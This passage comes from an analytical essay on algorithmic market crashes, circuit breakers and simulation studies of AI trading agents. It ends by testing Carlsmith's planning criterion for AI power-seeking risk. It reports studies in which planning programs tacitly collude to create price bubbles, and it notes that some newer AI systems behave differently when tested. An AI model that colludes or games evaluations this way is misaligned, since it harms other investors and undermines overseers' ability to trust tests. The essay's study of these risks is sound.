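Cancellation could also hurt people who had helped to steady the market. A trader who bought that share for $15 and resold it for $30 would have the purchase cancelled but not the sale. They would then have to buy a share for about $40 to deliver what they had sold, turning a $15 profit into a $10 loss. That gave firms a good reason to stop buying when prices looked absurd.

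Knight's $460 million loss was also mostly a transfer. Its own orders had pushed up the prices of the shares it bought, and the people who sold to it gained. But Knight couldn't recover the money by waiting for prices to rebound, and the loss took it to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. The loss was less than 0.05% of the $1 trillion, but it did more obvious lasting damage to Knight than the 2010 crash did to most shareholders.

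### The $1 trillion in Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's fourth premise also mentions more than $1 trillion of damage, but he is counting lasting damage, so the simple trading programs of 2010 came nowhere near his threshold. For comparison, he puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about $770 billion, and Covid-19 in the United States at about $16 trillion. The first two figures, like his threshold, are in 2021 dollars. Disasters like these kill people, destroy homes and keep survivors from working, and that damage, unlike the market losses of 2010, does not reverse within half an hour.

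Even if the $6 billion in transfers, a generous estimate, had all been destroyed instead, the loss would have been about 0.6% of the threshold. The threshold applies to the combined damage from many systems, so smaller incidents could add up, but reaching it would take more than 2,000 losses the size of Knight's. The premise also requires the damage to come from AI systems seeking power in unintended ways, which none of these trading programs did.

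A fall in market value can do lasting damage if it goes on long enough. Companies may be unable to raise money, and people who borrowed against their shares may have to sell or go bankrupt. The 2010 recovery left little time for any of this, so how much harm a crash does depends largely on how it ends.

### How the futures market stopped falling in 2010

A safeguard called Stop Logic caused the five-second pause in E-mini trading. It briefly stops trading when waiting stop-loss orders would, if triggered, cause trades too far from the current price, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points, or about 0.6%. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Stop Logic is itself a reactive rule, aimed at cascades in which one stop-loss order triggers the next.

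Prices steadied after the pause even though, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the large sell program kept going. This timing suggests that the pause worked, but the price had also fallen far enough to attract buyers, and some of them might have arrived without a pause.

The feedback model shows why a five-second pause could be enough, but only if something changes during it. With a gain of 0.9, a 1-point fall eventually becomes a fall of 10 points. Suppose a pause begins after five rounds, when the price has fallen 4.1 points. If nothing changes during the pause, selling resumes afterwards and the total fall still reaches 10 points. If enough buyers return to lower the gain to 0.5, the price falls only about another 0.7 points, for a total of about 4.8.

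### October 1987: a selling rule in a slower market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6%, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. One suspected cause was *portfolio insurance*, a strategy in which a fund uses a computer model to decide how many shares to hold at each price level. The fund sells as prices fall and buys as they rise.

Suppose the managers of a $100 million fund never want it to be worth less than $80 million. They follow a rule of holding shares worth three times the difference between the fund's value and $80 million, so they start with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall 10%, the fund loses $6 million and is worth $94 million. The rule now allows only $42 million in shares, so the managers must sell $12 million of the remaining $54 million into a falling market.

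*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) explains that portfolio insurers usually sold index futures instead of shares because it was cheaper. They ran their models only periodically and then traded in batches, so each round of feedback took much longer than in 2010. A week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* had already reported fears that the strategy could turn a falling market into a rout.

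By the end of Friday 16 October, the S&P 500 had dropped more than 9% in a week, and the insurers had not yet made all the sales their models required. Some other institutions foresaw these sales and sold first. Their foresight added to the selling, as it did with the planner that had 200 shares to sell.

On the Monday, portfolio insurers made about 40% of the futures sales that didn't come from market makers. Investigators disagreed about how much this mattered. The SEC thought it had concentrated and sped up the selling, and that other investors had bought less because they couldn't tell how much more was coming. A Chicago Mercantile Exchange committee accepted that portfolio insurance had contributed significantly but said that portfolio insurance alone could not explain the size of the crash. The acting chairman of the CFTC said the trading records did not fit the theory of a downward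 spiral between futures and shares.

Fear and poor information also contributed. Reports of completed trades arrived more than an hour late, and many investors later told the economist Robert Shiller that they had reacted more to the price falls than to any news.

People had time to respond, though it took them most of two days. Futures traders faced *margin calls*, demands for cash to cover their losses, that were about ten times the usual size, and banks were nervous about lending them the money. On Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve publicly promised to supply the financial system with cash. It also pushed short-term interest rates down and encouraged the big New York banks to keep lending. Citicorp's loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion that day, compared with a normal level of $200–400 million.

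Around midday on Tuesday, the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in many index futures and options. Share prices began to recover during the suspension, but fell again when futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m. They began a lasting rise later in the afternoon, once enough companies had announced plans to buy back their own shares. Carlson gives the Federal Reserve much of the credit for the return to normal trading. Even so, options prices implied that investors expected about twice the usual volatility for the rest of the year.

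### October 2014: a reversal without a halt

The price of US government debt also swung suddenly on 15 October 2014, and trading never stopped. Between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m., the yield on ten-year Treasury notes fell from 2.02% to 1.86%, and by 9:45 it was back at 1.99%. A lower yield means a higher price, so the price rose by about 1.4% and then fell most of the way back. That rise was small, but there was no news to explain it, and this is one of the world's most heavily traded markets.

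*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), the official report by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC, found no single cause. Disappointing retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but a surprise of that size would normally have lowered the yield by only about 0.02 percentage points. The report also found no large order that set off the move, as the sell program may have done in 2010.

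They did find that the quantity waiting in the order book was about a fifth of its usual level, while trading volume was six to ten times its average. Firms trading with their own money, many of them at high speed, accounted for almost three-quarters of trading in ten-year notes as prices rose. Some of their programs bought aggressively and added to positions they already had, which would have pushed prices up further. Others kept offering to sell, which probably helped prevent sudden jumps between one price and the next.

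Some traders switched off their automatic pricing systems and dealt by hand or by telephone. But the exchanges cancelled no trades, and the electronic markets for the notes themselves had no circuit breakers at the time. The reversal qualifies the lesson of 2010 because it shows that a very fast price move can end without a halt.

### October 2025: forced sales of cryptocurrency

On 10 October 2025, the US government announced steep new tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that Bitcoin fell 18% from its record high and that more than $19 billion of borrowed positions were forcibly closed within 24 hours.

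The $19 billion is the total value of the positions that were forcibly closed, not the amount that traders lost. Suppose a trader puts up $10 to hold $100 of Bitcoin. If the price falls to $91, the exchange sells the Bitcoin automatically while $1 of the trader's money is left. The trader loses at most $10, but the sale adds about $91 to the total. Such sales can push the price down and trigger more sales, like the loss spirals that Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe.

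If the price falls to $85 before the exchange can sell, the trader's money doesn't cover the loss, and an insurance fund has to pay the other $5. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes how these funds ran out on 10–11 October. Several exchanges then used *auto-deleveraging*, in which the exchange closes winning traders' positions to settle those of traders who can't pay. This limits further forced selling, because the exchange doesn't have to find new buyers in a falling market, but it takes positions away from people who had correctly predicted the fall or were protecting themselves against it.

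*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that one exchange, Hyperliquid, closed about $2.05 billion of positions in this way during the day, and the main episode lasted five minutes. The effects on Hyperliquid may have lasted much longer. *Autodeleveraging* found that the value of open positions there had dropped by nearly half, while the value at its larger rival, Binance, had returned to its earlier level.

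News clearly started the fall, but how much the forced sales added is less clear. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the branching as subcritical, with a branching ratio below 1, but such a ratio still allows a lot of amplification. Most researchers also lack a full record of the sales. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance no longer publishes data on individual forced sales, so researchers have to study the effects of the sales instead.

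FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) notes that cryptocurrency markets trade around the clock and have no automatic halts like those on stock exchanges. Prices still partly recovered. AMINA Bank's *Market Update* (2025) put Bitcoin at $115,000 five days later, up from a low of $102,000. But FTI Consulting says a broader sell-off continued into December, so the recovery was less complete than in 2010, when prices regained almost all their losses.

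| Event | Size of the move | Speed | Cause | Trading halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 1987 | Dow down 22.6% | One day | Several, with the role of portfolio insurance disputed | Some futures and options, the next day |
| E-mini, 2010 | Down about 5% | Under five minutes | Probably a large sale in a thin market | Five seconds |
| US Treasuries, 2014 | Yield down 0.16 points, then back | 12 minutes | Unknown | None |
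| Cryptocurrency, 2025 | Bitcoin down 18% from its high | Hours, with the worst forced closures in minutes | Tariff news, then forced sales | No automatic halt |

Some of the sharp falls of 2026 were much slower and gave people time to change their minds, which they hardly had in the worst minutes of 2010. In June, Seoul's stock market halted trading twice as investors sold technology shares, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul*. In November, individual investors who had been selling during a fall bought more than $100 million of shares in the last ten minutes of the day, according to International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026). Later that month, worries about AI companies helped push the S&P 500 down by well over 5% in five trading days, according to Kawa's *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* (2026).

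### Circuit breakers for the market and for single shares

In May 2010, US stock exchanges had market-wide circuit breakers, but the first required a 10% fall in the Dow, which was down about 9% at its lowest point. Regulators later changed the thresholds to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, so a crash of the same size would probably stop trading now.

They also introduced a rule for single shares called Limit Up-Limit Down. The rule bans trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes, according to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the US securities industry. The band is 5% either way for some shares and wider for others. If the price doesn't move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. With a 5% band, nobody could have sold a $40 Accenture share for less than $38 at first, let alone for one cent.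 A separate change requires market makers to keep their prices within a reasonable range of the market, which rules out the old stub quotes.

The band moves with the price, so it does little to stop a slower fall. If a share loses 1% a minute, its average over the previous five minutes is only about 2.5% above its current price, so it never reaches the edge of a 5% band. Even on 19 October 1987, the Dow fell by an average of less than 0.1% a minute. A steady decline like that would trigger only the market-wide circuit breakers.

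### Controls inside trading firms

Circuit breakers respond to price moves whatever their cause, but they are poorly suited to a fault like Knight's, which spread orders over 154 stocks while most of the market was working normally. The SEC's *market access rule* deals with such faults by requiring brokers to control the orders they send to an exchange. The law firm Seward & Kissel explains in *SEC FINES KNIGHT CAPITAL $12 MILLION* that the rule is meant to stop brokers from endangering their own finances, other traders and the markets.

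The SEC adopted the rule in 2010, two years before Knight's failure, so the rule alone was not enough to prevent it. The SEC (2013) announced its case against Knight as the first under the rule. It said that Knight's reviews had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, and that the firm should also have considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what the failure had already cost.

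Firms and exchanges can also limit the size and price of orders, slow down a program that sends too many messages, or use a *kill switch* to cut it off. Knight's router had no such automatic cut-off.

However, a cut-off that protects one firm can hurt the rest of the market. In 2010, automatic pauses at many firms removed buyers just when the market needed them. A kill switch works much better against a malfunction than against an interaction failure, where the programs it stops may be the ones that would still buy.

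### Do halts help?

The usual argument for a halt is that it gives people time to find out what is happening. *Critical Market Crashes* adds that brokers can use the time to contact their clients, get new instructions and collect money to cover losses. The main worry is that traders will rush to sell before a halt because they fear being unable to sell during it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it.

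Something similar happened on 19 October 1987. Shortly after 1 p.m., news broke that the chairman of the SEC had said he might at some point want to discuss a very temporary trading halt with the New York Stock Exchange. Rumours spread that the exchange would close, and according to Carlson, traders sold more because they feared being stuck with their holdings. In the feedback model, this extra selling corresponds to a higher gain, which makes the fall larger if the halt never comes.

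*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) found no consensus in earlier research on *price limits*, which forbid trading beyond a certain price. A study of 439 shares in Taiwan and research on the Korean market both found a magnet effect, but prices of US Treasury bond futures tended to turn back as they approached the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that limits calmed trading in China.

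Comparing countries doesn't settle whether circuit breakers reduce losses in a crash. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. That is a reason not to expect too much of circuit breakers, but it doesn't show that they made the losses larger, because the countries differed in many other ways.

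The magnet effect is probably weaker for very short, unexpected pauses. Traders can see when the S&P 500 is approaching a 7% fall, and they have a reason to sell before trading stops for some time. They can't normally see how many stop-loss orders are waiting, so a Stop Logic pause would be hard to predict, and they have much less reason to sell ahead of a five-second pause. Halts also work better when exchanges coordinate them, which the stock exchanges failed to do in 2010.

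## Are markets safer when the trading programs plan?

Researchers have mostly studied this question in simulated markets, with mixed results. In one simulation, programs that could plan learned to create price bubbles and sell out together. In another, language models that reasoned about likely outcomes made fewer needless withdrawals from a fund than simpler programs that had learned by trial and error.

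### Q-learning

The simpler programs in these experiments use *Q-learning*. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that a Q-learning program keeps a table with one number for each combination of situation and action. The number is an estimate of the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation. After each trade, the program updates the relevant number:

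new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight given to new experience, and γ is the weight given to later profits. If the old estimate is $160, α is 0.1 and γ is zero, a profit of $200 raises the estimate to $164. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another in case that one is better. It experiments less as training goes on.

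The program compares actions before choosing one, which looks a little like planning, but its table contains only scores, with no model of how the market would respond to each action. If conditions change, the program has to try the actions again to find out what they are now worth. Goldstein calls this basic version "reactive Q-learning".

A program can learn to give up some profit now for more later without predicting what will happen in between, because the discount factor γ feeds later profits back into its earlier estimates.

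### How reactive programs learn to collude

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which several Q-learning programs traded as speculators. The programs were given the asset's value but not the amount that *noise traders*, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, were about to trade. A market maker set the price, and another group of investors, who used no information about the asset's value, bought more when the price was low. The programs could not communicate, and the only history they could use was the previous period's price and asset value.

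Speculators in this position earn more if they all trade less. Suppose two of them know that a share is worth $1.20 more than its price, and the price they both pay rises by 10 cents for every 100 shares they buy in total.

| A buys | B buys | A's profit | B's profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 300 | $180 | $180 |
| 400 | 300 | $200 | $150 |
| 400 | 400 | $160 | $160 |

A and B each make more in that round by buying 400, whatever the other does. But if both buy 400, each gets $160 instead of $180. In the simulations, the programs often learned to hold back anyway, in two quite different ways.

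When there was little noise trading and prices were not very efficient, the programs learned *price triggers*. They traded cautiously until the price moved too far from its usual level, and then they traded aggressively. In the example, a speculator who abandons caution and buys 400 shares gains an extra $20 once, but then loses $20 in every round of aggressive trading that follows. The speculator therefore loses money overall if the aggressive trading lasts more than one round.

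Price triggers work only if the price shows whether everyone is holding back. An extra 10-cent rise is a clear sign that someone has bought more if noise traders usually move the price by only a cent, but not if they often move it by 50 cents. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational speculators can't sustain collusion with price triggers when there is a lot of noise trading or prices are highly efficient.

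Yet the programs also made unusually high profits in noisy markets, because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a program estimates a profit of $160 from buying 400 shares and $150 from buying 300. Noise traders then happen to push the price 10 cents above the share's value, and the program loses $40 on 400 shares. With α at 0.1, its estimate for 400 falls to $140, so it switches to 300. It rarely tries 400 again, so the estimate stays too low.

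A lucky profit doesn't have the lasting effect of an unlucky loss. A profit of $360 would raise the estimate for 400 shares to $180, but the program would keep buying 400, and ordinary results would gradually bring the estimate back down. Aggressive strategies have more variable profits, so they are more likely to suffer an unlucky loss that makes a program abandon them. Once all the programs are cautious, they earn collusive profits without having learned to punish one another.

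Goldstein calls the price triggers "artificial intelligence" and the bias "artificial stupidity". With a moderate amount of noise, neither worked well, so the programs did not collude. When they did collude, by either mechanism, liquidity fell and prices became less informative. Lower liquidity makes the market more vulnerable to a crash, though it is not a crash itself.

Dou and colleagues describe the study as a qualitative proof of concept. All their speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which helps collusion, although the researchers say it isn't strictly necessary. They argue that real firms may also stick to similar, basic algorithms, because if one upgraded, it would start a race that left them all with minimal profits. That seems doubtful, because the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up, so it would face the same temptation as a speculator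 who buys 400 shares.

More sophisticated learners don't always reach collusive profits either. In *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), programs that learned with neural networks disturbed the returns the others were learning from, so they learned less well and made smaller profits. Even without collusion, the market was less efficient and less liquid than the study's benchmark.

### How planning programs learn to create bubbles

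More advanced versions of Q-learning have some way of anticipating what will happen next. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), Dou and the same two colleagues modelled speculators with explicit planning modules. The model market also contained *positive-feedback investors*, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs with a limited ability to correct wrong prices.

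Positive-feedback investors give speculators a reason to push the price away from what the asset is worth. Suppose a share is worth $10, and speculators buy 1,000 shares, moving the price steadily from $10.00 to $10.50. They pay $10.25 a share on average. The rise attracts positive-feedback investors, whose buying takes the price to $11.50. The speculators then sell their 1,000 shares at an average of $11.25, which lowers the price to $11.00. They have made $1,000, and other investors have paid more than $10 for shares worth $10.

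If nobody else had bought in response to the rising price, the speculators would have sold at the same average price they paid and made nothing. A program designed to maximize only immediate profit would not have made the first purchase, because it meant paying $10.25 for a $10 share.

Speculators who want to do this together face two difficulties. One is that each wants to sell first. If two speculators hold 500 shares each, the first to sell gets about $11.38 a share and the second about $11.13, so each has a reason to sell a little before the other, and the plan can fail before the bubble has grown. The other is that if no large bubble forms, the speculators have no good way to penalise one who sold early.

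In the simulations, the planning programs overcame both difficulties without communicating, by learning a more complicated set of price triggers. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and then exploited them. They also learned to do the reverse, pushing prices too low. In one example Goldstein describes, an asset's value rises, the programs drive its price up much further, and then they sell until the price matches the new value. Reactive Q-learning did not produce this pattern.

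This is the most direct evidence that planning can make a market less stable, because the programs compared are all Q-learners and differ mainly in whether they plan. But the harm also depends on the positive-feedback investors, who follow a simple reactive rule that the planners make money by triggering.

The basic idea is older than AI trading. The economists De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that rational speculators may amplify the effect of positive-feedback traders. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning programs that trade with an automated market maker, which sets prices by a formula. The planning experiment's new finding is that programs can discover the strategy for themselves and coordinate it without an agreement. This is a problem for regulators, who have traditionally looked for evidence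 of communication or intent before treating behaviour as collusion.

In 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee suggested that models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*.

Goldstein thinks such experiments are quite a reliable guide to real markets because, unlike human volunteers, the programs can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. But a program trained in a simulated market may still behave differently in a real one, which has more kinds of trader and constantly changing conditions. Goldstein's argument also may not hold for newer AI systems, since some of them behave differently when tested.

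### When to take money out of a fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reports a more favourable result for programs that reason about the future. It compares Q-learning programs with language models as investors in a mutual fund. Each investor has to decide whether to withdraw its money before the fund's investment matures.

The right choice depends on what the others do. Suppose ten investors each have $100 in a fund whose assets will grow by 10%. To pay out $100 early, the fund has to sell assets worth $125, because it can't find a good buyer quickly. If everyone stays, each investor gets $110. If four leave, the fund has to sell half its assets, and the six who stay get only about $92 each. An investor who expects four others to leave should leave too, even though everyone would be better off if they all stayed.

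In the researchers' benchmark theory, all investors withdraw if the fund's prospects are bad enough, and all stay if the prospects are good enough. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each investor expects the others to do.

Both kinds of program behaved as the theory predicts at the two extremes. In the middle range, the Q-learners learned a sharp cut-off, so they all stayed or all left. The language models made different predictions about what other investors would do, even with identical prompts, and only some of them withdrew.

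The Q-learners did much worse when the investment might default. Suppose staying pays $137.50 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise. The average payoff is still $110, so an investor who cares only about the average should ignore the change. But a Q-learner with an estimate of $110 and α at 0.1 will lower that estimate to $99 after a single default. Withdrawing then looks better, at $100, and a program that withdraws gets no data on what staying would have paid.

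Researchers call this the *hot stove effect*, after the way a person might avoid a stove after one burn. Much the same bias eliminated aggressive strategies in the trading experiment, which made the programs cautious and kept their profits high. With the fund, the cautious action was to withdraw, and the Q-learners withdrew far too often, even when the fund's prospects were good. The language models calculated the average payoff and were largely unaffected by the risk of default.

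Language models also coordinated better when each received slightly different private information about the fund. This led them to form similar beliefs about what the others would do, and they withdrew close to the point the theory predicts. The same change made Q-learners withdraw more than was efficient, with some leaving and others staying.

A question-and-answer piece on the study (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025) describes the choice as one between stability and predictability. Language models are better for stability. Q-learners are easier to predict as a group, but they often coordinate on the wrong action.

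Planning is not the only possible explanation for the difference. The language models did compare the likely results of staying and leaving, which is close to Carlsmith's definition of planning. But they also started with extensive knowledge from training, possibly including economists' work on bank runs, while the Q-learners started with almost none. Anand and colleagues argue that the models weren't just recalling known solutions, because their partial withdrawals in the middle range match neither of the outcomes in the theory. This argument is reasonable for the middle range but weaker where the models' answers agree with the theory.

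The fund experiment also gave investors no chance to profit by first misleading the others, because they could only stay or leave. That chance is what made planning harmful in the bubble experiment.

### Language models in a falling market

A language model can also make a crash worse without trying to exploit anyone. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model 108 market snapshots, three times each, and asked each time for a single order to buy, sell or hold. Each snapshot contained recent prices and details of a 300-share holding. Half also included an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation.

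Without that report, the models responded differently to falling prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its holding was already worth 3% less than it had cost. After a fall, Gemini bought in up to 67% of cases if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for a share worth $100. Up to 800 agents, each with 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes. An agent bought or sold with the probabilities measured from one of the models, and when it sold, it sold all its shares at once. *Value traders* bought whenever the price was below $100 and sold whenever it was above. As prices became more volatile, each order moved the price more, up to five times the normal amount.

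Without agents, a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. The same program caused a flash crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and 94% of runs with 300. The 300 agents held 90,000 shares in total, fewer than the program sold, but they tended to sell when the price was already falling. It took many more Gemini agents to have a similar effect. Flash crashes occurred in 58% of runs with 600 Gemini agents and 92% with 800, while Luna agents made no difference.

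The agents also deepened a crash that was already severe. A larger sale, of 220,000 shares in five minutes, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The investors who owned those agents ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had held their shares.

The fall deepened to 35.9% when the 400 agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, because they sold before the value traders could absorb the previous sales. Mixing the three models helped, since one third of the agents then followed Luna and ignored price changes. The larger crash was 12.8% deep with the mixture.

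The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern because the probabilities for each market situation came from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the flash-crash rate mostly ranged from 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents, and from 0% to 100% with 800 Gemini agents.

The market was also thin. The 120,000 shares were worth about $12 million, compared with $4.1 billion for the 2010 sale. When value traders bought twice as much, the smaller sale lowered the price by an average of only 2.2% in a market with 400 DeepSeek agents.

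The prompt also mattered. In another version, the researchers gave the agents different investor personalities, including a momentum trader who follows price trends. Luna agents had been harmless before, but with these prompts 400 of them turned the smaller sale into a flash crash in every run.

### What stopped the simulated crashes

Wang and Saxena tested two main safeguards, both of which work without any decision by the language model. A *fast freeze* stops the agents' orders for ten minutes after the price falls unusually sharply within a minute. *Hard limits* cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full holding. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. For comparison, it includes Limit Up-Limit Down, the exchange pause for single shares.

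| Safeguard | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Hard limits | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast freeze | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast freeze and hard limits | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| *No agents in the market* | *2.6%* | *9.2%* |

The fast freeze removed the agents' whole effect in both cases. Its main drawback was false alarms. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because Gemini's own buying moved the price.

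Investors might also worry about being stuck with their shares when bad news is true. In a test where the share's real value fell by 8%, agents without safeguards pushed the price about 10% below the new value. With both safeguards, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value, so investors who held on did better than those whose agents sold near the bottom.

A limit on losses can do harm if it makes the agent sell. When the researchers replaced the 3% trading stop with a stop-loss that sold the holding at the same threshold, the price more than halved in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales triggered the next, as in the feedback model with a gain above 1. The fast freeze didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

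These results probably make freezing the agents look easier than it would be. The value traders in the simulation never withdraw from the market or run out of money, so they keep buying while the agents are frozen. In 2010, many of the firms that might have bought had paused their own systems.

### Were the language-model agents planning?

The agents in the simulated market followed a reactive policy and did not plan, even though their table of selling probabilities came from language models. Each agent looked up the probability for the recent price change and its own profit or loss, then decided at random, with that probability, whether to sell.

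It is harder to say whether the models were planning when they gave the original answers. They may have predicted that the price would keep falling and compared selling with holding. But the snapshots didn't include how many shares other people wanted to buy or how many other agents held the same shares, so the models had no good way to predict how a sale would affect the market. A rule such as "sell if the price is falling and the holding is losing money" would give similar answers.

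Wang and Saxena checked the table against Luna's live decisions in a scenario with a fake headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same number as with the table. This shows that the table was a good substitute in that scenario. They did not report a similar check for price falls without a headline, where DeepSeek did the most damage.

Researchers could run a better test by telling the model that hundreds of identical agents are about to make the same decision in a thin market, and seeing whether its answer changes. A change would be evidence of planning, but it would not necessarily make the market safer, because the model might try to sell before the others do.

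### Real firms and the Bank of England

Trading firms don't yet seem to hand many trading decisions to agents of this kind. In the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

Small investors may be adopting AI trading agents faster. According to Wang and Saxena, the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for such agents by September 2026. The simulations had only a few hundred agents, but nobody has shown that Robinhood's customers are as alike as those agents, which all held the same share, mostly used the same model, and traded in a thin market.

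Published designs for such agents have weak safeguards. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 designs from academic papers and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had public code, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These were research prototypes that did not send orders to a broker, so a firm that used one could add its own limits. US and European rules already require such controls for conventional trading programs.

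The Bank of England has become more concerned. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was running simulations to study the risks, focusing on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

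Breeden's speech came closest to proposing specific remedies, though she presented them as ideas to explore. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also examine two possible safeguards. One was to include public-policy goals in the agents' objectives. The other was to create guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

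Changing a trading program's objective makes most sense for programs that plan. A planner could, for example, penalize options that would deepen a market fall, if its model could predict that effect. A program that follows a fixed rule would need a new rule instead. Firms would have little reason to make either change on their own, because they would give up some profit while the whole market shared the benefit.

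A market-wide kill switch would stop both reactive and planning programs, but it would also stop programs that were buying. Losing those buyers would do more harm if AI agents came to supply much of the market's liquidity.

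## Do these crashes count against the planning criterion?

Someone who thinks that the crashes refute the planning criterion could argue as follows:

1. According to the criterion, only AI systems that plan are dangerous.
2. Trading programs did great harm in 2010 and 2012.
3. Those programs did not plan.
4. Therefore the criterion is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the criterion has to reject one of them.

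The planning criterion is hard to defend by denying that these crashes did harm. The market recovered quickly in 2010, but Knight Capital's loss nearly bankrupted the firm, and a program that can do that is dangerous in the ordinary sense of the word.

Waddell & Reed's 9% rule and Knight's Power Peg did not plan, but nobody outside the firms knows whether the high-frequency programs did. The argument against the criterion needs only one harmful program that did not plan, and Power Peg is the better example. One firm's faulty software caused Knight's loss, and the SEC described how the code worked. A defender of the criterion could suggest that programs that did plan, and whose code is still secret, caused the Flash Crash.

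A more sophisticated program can also lack plans, so a defender of the criterion wouldn't solve the problem by saying that Power Peg was too simple to count as AI. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, agents that looked up selling probabilities measured from a language model made crashes much worse.

The remaining claim, that only planners are dangerous, is false if it covers every kind of danger. A stock-market crash is not needed to refute it, since an image classifier that mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue can kill a patient without planning anything. The claim is so easy to refute that perhaps nobody holds it.

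### What Carlsmith uses planning for

Carlsmith says at the start of his 2021 report that he is discussing "a very specific type of worry", and that there are many other ways to worry about AI, including about existential catastrophes. He later predicts that any systems with all three of his properties will exist alongside a wide variety of systems without them, and that these other systems may also have large effects on the world. His view therefore allows for serious harm from a program that doesn't plan.

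Carlsmith includes planning because instrumental convergence affects only systems that choose actions by their expected results. He says he likes the word "planning" partly because people loosely say a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, but are less tempted to say it is planning to. His later *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* also lists planning among the necessary features of a system that might seek to take over. In the 2025 essay, he writes that people can probably get a lot of useful work from AI systems that aren't "dangerous in this way", which leaves open that they are dangerous in other ways.

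"Only planners are dangerous" could therefore mean several things:

| Possible meaning | Do the crashes refute it? |
|---|---|
| Only planners can do serious harm | Yes, Knight's loss is enough |
| Only planners will seek power as a means to something else | No, there is no sign that any of the programs sought power |
| Only planners can cause an existential catastrophe | No, the harm was far too small to test this |

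Carlsmith's argument relies on the claim about power-seeking. He doesn't make the stronger claim about existential catastrophe, though he considers power-seeking the most salient way for unintended AI behaviour to cause one.

In a footnote to his definition of advanced capability in the 2021 report, Carlsmith writes that he is erring on the side of "necessary" rather than "sufficient" for riskiness. The remark is about how capable a system must be, so it doesn't imply that a system must plan to be risky. He set the capability threshold low enough to include some weaker systems that might not be threatening even in large numbers, and he doubts that any such threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

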